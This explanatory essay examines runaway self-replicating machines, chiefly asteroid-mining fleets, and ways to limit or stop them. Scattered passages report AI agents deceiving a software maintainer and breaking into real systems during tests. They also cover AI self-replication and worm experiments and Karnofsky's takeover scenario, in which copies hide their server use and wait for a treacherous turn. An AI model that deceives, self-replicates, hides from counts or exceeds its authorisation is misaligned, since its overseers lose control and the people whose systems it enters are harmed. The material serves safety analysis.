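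Recent AI agents have gone further than working around shortages. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that some had tried to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code during cybersecurity tests, as Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports. The volunteer refused. The Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, but nobody had told them to deceive anyone. It concluded that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

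These agents had learned from human writing, which is full of persuasion and trickery. A controller trained only on data about ore and furnaces would learn neither. But a builder today would probably start from a general model, because good ones already exist, and that model would have learned about people as well as engineering.

If the fleet does run on fixed procedures, people can outplan it. The American campaign against the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, worked this way. Female screwworms usually mate only once, so the government released huge numbers of sterile males, and the females that mated with them laid eggs that never hatched. The flies could not work out what was happening. A fleet programmed to collect any refined metal it found might likewise keep collecting bait that ruined its furnaces.

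But the screwworm has since spread back through Central America into Mexico, and nobody has found an affordable way to control cane toads across a continent. Intelligence helps people find a replicator's weakness, but they still have to reach the whole population and keep paying for the campaign.

### Ordinary minds in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines could defeat humanity without any of them being smarter than a person. He imagines an AI system that can do whatever a human can do while working remotely at a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the developer could afford a great many copies:

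copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose training a system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, which he compares to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

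Karnofsky takes little comfort in people's ability to switch the computers off. The copies might persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them, or make a company's records look normal while using its servers for their own purposes. He expects them to wait until they have a real chance of winning, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems would want to overthrow anyone. He also makes the strong assumption that they coordinate, including many of the systems that people would turn to for help. In the experiments on goal drift, agents with different histories came to behave differently, and a population of copies might diverge in the same way. If a large share stayed loyal to humans, they would add to the numbers on the human side.

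"Smarter than humans" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a single machine or a whole population of them. Several hundred million skilled workers who cooperate closely and never sleep could do things that no person can. Bostrom calls this "collective superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky makes a good case that no individual machine has to be smarter than a person, but the population as a whole probably would be.

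A thousand mining robots with corrupted counters would dig faster than one, but they would be no better at predicting what their owners will do. If each robot had a planner as capable as a person, the fleet would be like Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs, but with its own power supply and factories, so its owners could not stop it by cutting off its power.

### Industry with nobody in charge

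In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story of a "production web" that grows out of ordinary business, without the machines needing to conspire.

1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Manufacturers join them whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers to start with.
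3. Together these companies need nothing from any company outside the web.
4. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, while people come to depend on their cheap goods.
5. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and the machines don't.

Critch in effect describes a self-replicating machine the size of an economy, growing on Earth instead of an asteroid. The 3D printers are its seed, and the industry has full closure because it needs nothing from outside.

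Critch tells the story of the production web in three versions. Software replaces the managers first in one and the engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate and keep up with the companies. All three end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. In the production web, companies keep automating because one that holds back loses business to one that doesn't, so shutting down a single company would achieve little.

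Why would software that served a company's shareholders let them suffocate? The story seems to need either software whose goals have already gone wrong or owners who can't agree to hold back. Critch includes some of the first, since he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training. A failure to agree could explain much of the rest. Each board might tell its software to consult the board less often, because slow companies lose, even if every board would prefer that they all slowed down.

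This is believable in the early stages but less so near the end, when every owner has the same interest in keeping the air breathable. The historical evidence is mixed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have done much worse with carbon dioxide, which is more expensive to give up.

Competition could also affect the asteroid miners before anything breaks. If one company's fleet stops at 1,024 machines, a rival's fleet can take the remaining ore. Each company therefore has a reason to set its limit high or leave it out, however simple its machines are. The companies Critch describes are not simple, though. By the end they are too well defended for people to stop, and much of their advantage comes from making decisions faster than humans can follow. He shows how machines could do enormous harm without a shared plan, but not how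 unintelligent machines could do it.

### An opponent that plans

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would have "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky lists as improving its own design, hacking, manipulating people, making money, inventing weapons, and planning well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans could detect and stop. This planning ability makes a superintelligence a much greater threat than a runaway fleet, because people would gain less from trying again if their first attempt to stop it failed.

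Suppose a fleet's owners have ten ways to stop it, each with a 30% chance of working. If the machines don't respond to these attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An opponent that had anticipated all ten would wait until it could counter each one. The attempts would then tend to fail together, and having ten would be little better than having one.

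Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, make the most pessimistic version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. When asked exactly how it would win, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a top chess program. A human opponent can't predict the program's moves but can be confident of losing.

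Yudkowsky and Soares are right that failing to think of a winning plan is poor evidence that none exists. Their chess comparison is less informative about how far good planning can make up for a lack of resources, because chess players begin with equal forces. Even the best program will lose to a strong player if it gives up enough pieces at the start. A new superintelligence would own no mines or factories and would have to get them through people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to succeed, but nobody has evidence about how large a disadvantage such a mind could overcome, and much of the disagreement about their conclusion is over this question.

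A runaway fleet of self-replicating robots has mines and factories but cannot plan. So its owners can fail to stop it several times and still succeed, as long as they do so before it has doubled too many times.

### What AI systems can do now

Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves as software. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and a copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it. The tests don't measure closure, but they give some idea of how much intelligence copying requires.

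A system does not need much intelligence to copy itself if people provide the computer and the tools. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two freely available models, less powerful than the commercial ones, could copy themselves when told to. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*.

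A model that had to find its own computers would need many more skills. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure them. It covers obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. On 11 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

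In the RepliBench tests, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install themselves on other computers and stay there. The tasks were simplified, and the AI Security Institute thought the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It had also seen no sign of a model trying to replicate without being told to. The Institute explains that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

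In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety group in California, tested whether an AI agent could break into another computer, copy a model's weights to it and start a working replica that could attack the next one. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a run that passed through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Commercial models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, so in their tests they copied a different model, Qwen.

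Palisade also ran a simulation in which one agent became 13,000 within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The group called this an upper limit because the simulation assumed an endless supply of poorly defended computers. In the real experiment, the target computers had deliberate security flaws, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the result "more a worm with a planner attached".

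The planner makes such a worm adaptable, but its copied weights came to about 119 gigabytes. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought that moving files that large through a company's network would almost certainly reveal the intruder.

Smaller models would be easier to hide. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which the AI company Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. A small model set up the software for running a model on eight of nine kinds of hardware, but small models made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence of steps. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, spread a much smaller model to all eight simulated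 devices in four out of five trials, but it ran on a separate server because it was far too big for the devices.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that no model has yet been both capable enough to complete the task and small enough to fit on its targets. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

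Even then, the worm would be slow. Setting up one small model on the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours at the speed the researchers measured, while an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of computers in minutes. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single copy would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices. That figure understates the threat, because the copies would share the work. If their number doubled every three days, they would reach two million devices after 21 doublings, or about nine weeks, provided nobody interfered and the vulnerable devices didn't run out.

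The two million devices would together provide about as much computing power as 40 previous-generation data-centre chips. Intelligence makes a replicator larger and slower, so simpler replicators win where simple copying works. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, small, stupid machines defeat clever ones for much the same reason. Intelligence is worth these disadvantages mainly where the surroundings are unfamiliar or somebody is fighting back.

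The most serious incident so far involved many capable agents, none of them superintelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate against people's wishes. It also shows that agents can do real harm while pursuing a modest aim, although these agents were not multiplying out of control and OpenAI could still switch them off.

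### What more intelligence would change

A more intelligent miner would probably cause fewer accidents. A simple miner with a burnt-out receiver counts no neighbours and starts building. A miner that understood why it counts neighbours would remember that it had 63 the day before and suspect its receiver. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of AI agents in realistic working situations, found that structured reasoning reduced uncontrolled replication. It also found that models equally able to copy themselves could pose very different levels of risk, and that pressure to survive could override their training.

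However, a system can recognise its mistake and still continue. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems because a set-up error had left the test connected to the internet. According to Help Net Security, the oldest of the three models recognised that the systems were real but kept attacking. Mythos 5, a more recent model, also recognised this but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped on its own, though it still went further than Anthropic would have liked.

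The faults that remained in an intelligent fleet would be harder to deal with. Its owners could no longer rely on its need for chips or a particular ore to limit its growth, because it might design a substitute. It might also protect a faulty goal from correction, and if it understood why its owners were counting its machines, it could hide some of them.

A builder would have to consider both how often a fleet runs away and how often people can stop it. In an invented example, a simple fleet has a 1% chance of running away, and its owners can stop 95% of runaways. An intelligent fleet has only a 0.1% chance of running away, but its owners can stop just 20% of runaways. The chance of a runaway that the owners can't stop is 0.05% for the simple fleet and 0.08% for the intelligent one. The intelligent fleet in this example is more dangerous, even though it runs away a tenth as often.

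## Can runaway replication be prevented or stopped?

The owners' chance of stopping a runaway fleet depends largely on what they built into it before launch. Alex Ellery, the engineer who thinks self-replicating probes are imminent, has also worked on restraining them. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, which he wrote with Eiben, proposes several safeguards for a lunar replicator and compares them to the layers of a navy's air defence. Each layer should catch what the last one missed, which works only if the layers fail for different reasons.

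### Withholding a supply

Ellery and Eiben's replicator depends on two supplies that people control. One is ordinary salt from Earth, because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. Without it, a factory can't make clear glass, silicone or some of its magnets, and can't renew the electrolyte it uses to extract metals. The other is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central mine near the lunar south pole. If those deliveries stopped, a factory could no longer make motors, tool steel or the vacuum tubes in its control circuits.

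Cutting off either supply would eventually stop new construction, but it might take a while because factories would have stocks and could strip dead machines for parts, and the proposed chemistry recycles some of its salt. A factory that processed enough lunar soil might also collect traces of sodium and chlorine from it. Dependence on a scarce ingredient may therefore only slow a replicator down. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, instead recommend making replicators depend on a fuel or vitamin that doesn't exist in any natural environment.

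An artificial fuel is a poor choice for a factory. The 1980 lunar design weighs 100 tons and draws 1.7 megawatts. Supplying that power would take about 5,400 tons a year of a rocket-type fuel holding 10 megajoules per kilogram. An artificial catalyst or chip that each machine needs in small amounts is more practical.

Supply limits also restrict where a fleet can work. Ellery and Eiben note that central hubs become bottlenecks as the fleet grows, and that the salt limit wouldn't work on Mars. Nobody can ship salt to another star, and Ellery (2022) accepts in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that such supply limits don't suit interstellar probes. A probe could instead carry a fixed stock of something it can't make, such as plutonium to keep its electronics warm. The usual isotope has a half-life of 88 years, so the stock would run down even if no probe used it.

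### Sending the instructions from outside

In a broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends a machine the plans for building a copy one step at a time, and the machine carries out each step as it arrives. Because the machine doesn't store the plans, all copying stops if the transmitter stops.

Broadcasting the plans differs from requiring a machine to receive a permission code before it copies itself. A small fault could delete the check for the code and let the machine copy itself without permission, but it could not supply the missing plans, which for the lunar seed are an estimated 272 billion bits. A broadcast therefore works much like a vitamin part. It also fails safely if the company goes bankrupt, since nobody would be transmitting.

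Near Earth, sending the whole description at ten million bits a second would take less than eight hours, and every machine could use the same transmission. But a machine with enough memory could record the plans and replay them later, so the designer would have to leave that memory out. An attacker could also set up another transmitter. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) suggests encrypting the broadcast, which would keep outsiders from reading the plans or sending their own.

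The drawback is that copying stops whenever the link is lost, for example when the Sun is between the Earth and the asteroid. A transmitter on Earth is also too far away to steer a drill through unfamiliar rock, so the machines would need their own programs for digging and repair. Only the construction plans would come from Earth.

### Counters, end dates and population caps

Ellery's counter imitates the telomeres at the ends of human chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. After about 50 divisions they are too short for the cell to divide again. In his design, the machine stores its instructions in tiny magnetic rings, with a tail of blank rings at one end. Before each generation the parent removes one ring from its tail, and its offspring receive the shortened tail. Copying ends when the tail has no rings left. He prefers removing a ring to lowering a stored number because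 removal is more robust.

Each machine makes two copies and stays in service, so the population triples every generation. A tail of thirteen blank rings allows thirteen generations and therefore 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines. Because the tail limits only the number of generations, Ellery's design needs a second counter to stop each parent after two copies. He warns that a fault in that counter could cause uncontrolled growth much like cancer.

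If the second counter stuck in the founding machine and all its descendants inherited the fault, each machine would make one copy per cycle for as long as it ran. Even if every tail worked perfectly and no line exceeded thirteen generations, there would be about 21 billion machines after 40 cycles.

A fault could also stop the tail from limiting replication. Most human tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and a replicator could rebuild its tail in a similar way because it must be able to make blank memory rings for its offspring. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes a simpler account from Ellery, in which the copying head always starts one place further along. If the head slipped back to the first place, the tail would never shorten.

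As a last safeguard, Ellery adds a computer virus that activates if a machine starts a third copy in one generation. The virus rewrites the machine's neural circuits so that they only output their own settings and can't be used to build anything. He considered setting all the connections to zero instead, but worried that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps. The virus is itself a stored rule, so an error could delete it.

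An end date limits a fleet that nobody is supervising. The same date must apply to the whole fleet, because if the clock restarted in each new machine, replication could continue indefinitely. The owners lose any useful work the machines could have done after that date, so they will be tempted to include a way to extend it, which a fault or a forged command might then trigger. A decaying power source is harder to extend by accident than a date stored in memory.

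A population cap that relies on machines counting each other by radio fails when a miner's receiver burns out, because the miner detects no neighbours and its count is too low. Distance can also make counts too low, even when every radio works. If probes are 5 light years apart, each count is at least five years out of date, and several probes may each build a copy when there is room for only one. A fixed stock of chips is a more reliable cap than a count, provided the machines can't make or salvage them.

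### Blueprints that scramble

The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error garbles all of it. A machine that lost its counter to such an error would also lose its plans for the furnace and the drill, and couldn't reproduce. This would largely remove the weakness that von Neumann's scheme reveals.

Many ordinary encryption methods confine the damage from an error to one short block of text, and in some a single flipped bit remains a single flipped bit after decoding. The designer needs a method that mixes every part of the blueprint with every other part. Even with such a method, the machine has to decode the blueprint before using it, and encryption doesn't protect the decoded version from errors. Like majority voting, encryption also can't correct a limit that an engineer set wrongly.

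Encryption makes replicators fragile, because one bad bit can end a line of machines unless they keep backups. Freeman Dyson was most interested in another use of encryption, protecting replicators from hijacking. He wondered whether cells had evolved anything similar against viruses. But a replicator that works alone has to carry its own key, so an attacker who captures one could eventually read the plans.

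### Inspecting every copy

As cancer shows, a lineage can lose several limits one at a time. In a hypothetical fleet limited by a counter, an end date and a radio cap, each new copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing each limit and also inherits any losses from its parent. For 30 generations, every machine builds two copies and then shuts down, and none of the limits is due to take effect during that time.

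1. The thirtieth generation has 2³⁰ machines, or about 1.07 billion.
2. The chance that a particular line has lost a particular limit by then is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.003.
3. The chance that it has lost all three is 0.003³, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.
4. Multiplying this by the number of machines gives about 29 machines without any limit.

Those 29 would carry on copying when the rest stopped.

If an inspector checks each copy and scraps any that has lost even one limit, every parent has all three. A machine without limits can then arise only if a copy loses all three at once, and the chance of that is one in a trillion for each copy. The fleet makes about 2.1 billion copies, so the chance of it happening even once is roughly one in 500, and the inspector would also have to miss that machine for it to survive. The inspector would scrap only about three machines in every 10,000.

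The calculation depends on the limits failing independently. If they shared a memory chip, for example, a single fault could remove all three. Even if that fault occurred only once in a million copies, the uninspected fleet would end up with about 32,000 unlimited machines instead of 29. Separating the limits would help far more than adding a fourth of the same kind.

Inspection can also fail if a parent uses itself as the standard, because a parent that has lost its counter will approve an offspring without one. Checksums avoid this for stored instructions, but a limit that depends on hardware needs a practical test. The inspector could send a new machine fake signals that imitate a full settlement and check that it refuses to build. This would catch a broken receiver, but the inspector would have to repeat the test during the machine's life because receivers can fail later.

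Ellery and Eiben would also prevent machines from learning after they leave the factory, so that their behaviour stays as tested. This creates a dilemma, because printed circuits vary and need some adjustment to work properly. Ellery and Eiben doubt that designers can safely allow a little learning or evolution and steer it, and argue that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. That seems too sweeping, since an imperfect inspector still greatly reduces the number of faulty machines. But it is a fair warning against relaxing the other safeguards because one seems to work.

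### Stopping a fleet that is already growing

If the safeguards fail, people have to destroy machines faster than the fleet builds them. Suppose a fleet of N machines doubles, and people destroy a fraction f of the machines at the end of each doubling time. That leaves 2N(1 − f) machines after the first doubling, so the fleet shrinks only if f is greater than one half.

If people remove only slightly more than half of the machines in each doubling time, the population shrinks slowly. Removing 60% per doubling time would take 62 doubling times to reduce a million machines to one, while removing 90% would take nine. People also have to find the last few machines, since any survivor that can copy itself will start the growth again.

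In practice, the owners are more likely to have a fixed number of ships and weapons than the ability to destroy a fixed percentage of the fleet each year. The table shows a fleet that doubles every year while its owners can destroy 1,000 machines at the end of each year.

| Years after the response begins | Starting with 900 machines | Starting with 1,100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 |
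| 2 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,600 |

The same effort ends an outbreak of 900 machines in four years but never ends one of 1,100. At this growth rate, an outbreak grows from 900 to 1,100 machines in about three and a half months.

Travel takes much longer than that. NASA's Dawn spacecraft took nearly four years to reach the asteroid Vesta, and a fleet that doubled every year would grow about fourteenfold during such a trip. A company that wants to be able to intervene should therefore station its equipment near the fleet before anything goes wrong. Ellery suggests the Moon for experimenting with self-replication without endangering the Earth, and responders could reach it in a few days.

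Owners would need to detect runaway replication while there were only a few extra machines. Freitas proposed finding replicators on Earth by their waste heat, but a few extra miners on an asteroid would be hard to notice that way. The Foresight guidelines recommend audit trails, which are records of what each replicator has made. If every machine and every shipment of parts had a serial number, the owners could compare these records with a regular count and trace any surplus machine to the one that built it. They would have to do the count themselves or use separate instruments, because a faulty miner's records might also be wrong.

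The effect of signal delay depends on how fast the machines multiply. Radio takes between about 10 and 35 minutes to travel from the Earth to most of the asteroid belt. That is too long for remote control of a fight between machines, but a population that doubles once a year would barely grow in that time. From the nearest star, a report would take 4.2 years to reach the Earth, and the reply would take another 4.2. Over those 8.4 years, a fleet that doubles every year would grow nearly 340-fold, while Freitas's factory, with its 52-year doubling time, would grow by about 12%.

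A stop order can still catch up with probes that have left for other stars, since radio travels faster than they do, but the owners might wait decades to learn how many had stopped.

Freitas and Merkle compare the response to a nanotechnology accident with the way cities fight fires. A small fire needs an extinguisher, a larger one needs the fire brigade, and a forest fire needs aircraft and thousands of people. They expect future responses to nanotechnology accidents to be equally effective. This is hard to accept for runaway replication on an asteroid, where nobody has yet built even the most basic means of stopping it.

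### Replicators that police replicators

One way to have help nearby is to send machines that hunt faulty ones. Jacobstein suggests deploying something like an immune system in advance to defend against dangerous nanotechnology. He acknowledges that a skilled attacker could reprogram it to attack what it was meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease, and expects a continuing contest between attack and defence.

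Police robots released late would be heavily outnumbered. If the owners release one police robot when there are already 1,024 rogue miners, and both kinds double every year, each police robot must destroy more than a thousand miners a year to reduce the number of miners. The owners would be tempted to make the police multiply faster than the miners, but the police would then be a more dangerous replicator than the miners.

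Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up such technologies, called a proposed nanotechnology shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, replies that refusing to develop defences would leave people helpless against anyone who built a weapon. This argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks but weaker for a mining accident, which the company can avoid by not building the miners.

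Police replicators can fail in the same ways as miners. Their limits can break, and they may stop recognising machines that are working properly. A rule that lets them multiply until they match the enemy's numbers is particularly risky, because overcounting the enemy would allow them to exceed their normal limit.

Ordinary machines that can't copy themselves would be safer police. If the owners need more police than they can ship, they could use police that copy themselves but depend on a vitamin part that the miners don't need. A faulty police robot would then run out of parts even if all its other limits had failed. The owners would have to keep supplying this part, so the method protects a mine near Earth much better than a line of interstellar probes.

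### The Foresight Guidelines

The most detailed published rules for replicators came from a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The participants, who included Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle, modelled their approach on the rules biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. The guidelines cover design, legal liability, insurance discounts for companies that comply, and restrictions on who may obtain the technology.

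The rules were not widely adopted. The nanotechnology company Zyvex became their first corporate supporter in June 2000, and its president said that funding agencies should require a pledge to follow them. But Merkle and Freitas both worked at Zyvex and had helped draft the rules, so its support was not very independent. Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious". By the sixth version, in 2006, Jacobstein had turned them into scorecards that researchers, companies and governments could use to rate themselves from 0 to 5. He admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made acceptance difficult.

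The guidelines came closest to influencing law in 2003, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Freitas and Merkle record that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

Some participants also wanted binding rules. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made of non-biological hardware, while allowing simulations to continue. The moratorium would cover a self-sufficient asteroid miner. Jacobstein was more doubtful about bans, because even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the few who ignored it. This objection is weaker for a 100-ton mining seed than for microscopic machines, since a rocket launch is very hard to hide.

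Freitas and Merkle would prohibit any replicator that is not "inherently safe". They define an inherently safe replicator as one that can't survive mutation or evolve, and that doesn't consume living things or compete with them for resources. This definition works better on Earth than on an asteroid. A mining robot whose builders forgot to set an upper limit on replication could meet both conditions and still use up all the accessible rock, because it wouldn't need to mutate and would encounter no living things.

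### What space law covers

Some general duties in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would apply to self-replicating machines, although the treaty has no rule specifically about them. A government must authorise its companies' activities in space and supervise them continually. It must also avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and consult other countries before starting an activity that might seriously interfere with theirs. A government that licensed a fleet of self-replicating machines it could not stop would have trouble showing that it was supervising the fleet.

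The law is less clear about the copies. Under the treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over an object it has registered and launched, but nobody launches a machine that another machine builds on an asteroid. Lawyers could argue that the copy has the same legal status as the original, or that it is a new object. The 1972 Liability Convention would also offer little help if a fleet consumed an unclaimed asteroid, because it covers harm to people and property. Later generations would lose the asteroid, but there would be no present owner to claim compensation.

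The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, maintains planetary protection rules mainly to stop spacecraft from carrying living organisms and organic material between worlds, not to control self-replicating machines. Missions to Mars must meet strict limits on microbes, but missions to most asteroids face few requirements. A sterile replicator could satisfy these rules and still consume the material at its landing site.

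Some recent proposals deal with self-replication in software. The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched in September 2025, and its organisers suggested a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorisation as one possible rule. A mining robot with a fixed program might not count as an AI system. A United Nations working group, whose mandate runs until 2027, is drafting principles for space mining. Those principles would be a good place to require operators to show, before launch, how they would stop a replicating fleet.

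### Doing without free-living replicators

Drexler and Phoenix argued that accidents were unlikely and that nobody needed machines that could operate and copy themselves in the open. A nanotechnology factory could contain many small, specialised machines that pass parts to one another. Jacobstein compares one of these machines, once removed from the factory, to a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory might still be able to make the parts for another factory, but it would use prepared chemicals and outside power.

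Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor test of whether a machine could get out of control. This is largely right, since a factory that can copy itself only from bottled chemicals is easier to stop than one that can use rock as raw material. But if a machine can use rock, its ability to copy itself still matters, because it determines whether the damage grows steadily or keeps doubling.

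The equivalent for mining is a factory that builds miners but not factories. Ellery and Eiben consider moving all production to central facilities but reject it as impractical, because it gives up most of the growth that makes replication attractive. A single factory making one machine a year would take over a thousand years to build 1,024.

A company could ship more factories, however. A hundred of them, each weighing 100 tons and making one 100-ton miner a year, would produce a thousand miners in ten years. If 5% of each miner's mass had to come from Earth, the company would launch about 15,000 tons. A replicator with the same need for vitamin parts would require about 5,200 tons to produce a similar number in the same time. Avoiding self-replication would require roughly three times as much launch mass, but a fault in one factory would add only one unwanted machine a year.

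The replicating fleet's mass advantage would be much larger if engineers achieved full closure. The fleet would then need only its 100-ton seed, while the hundred factories would still weigh 10,000 tons. The most dangerous design would also save the most, so a company choosing on cost alone would have a strong reason to build it.
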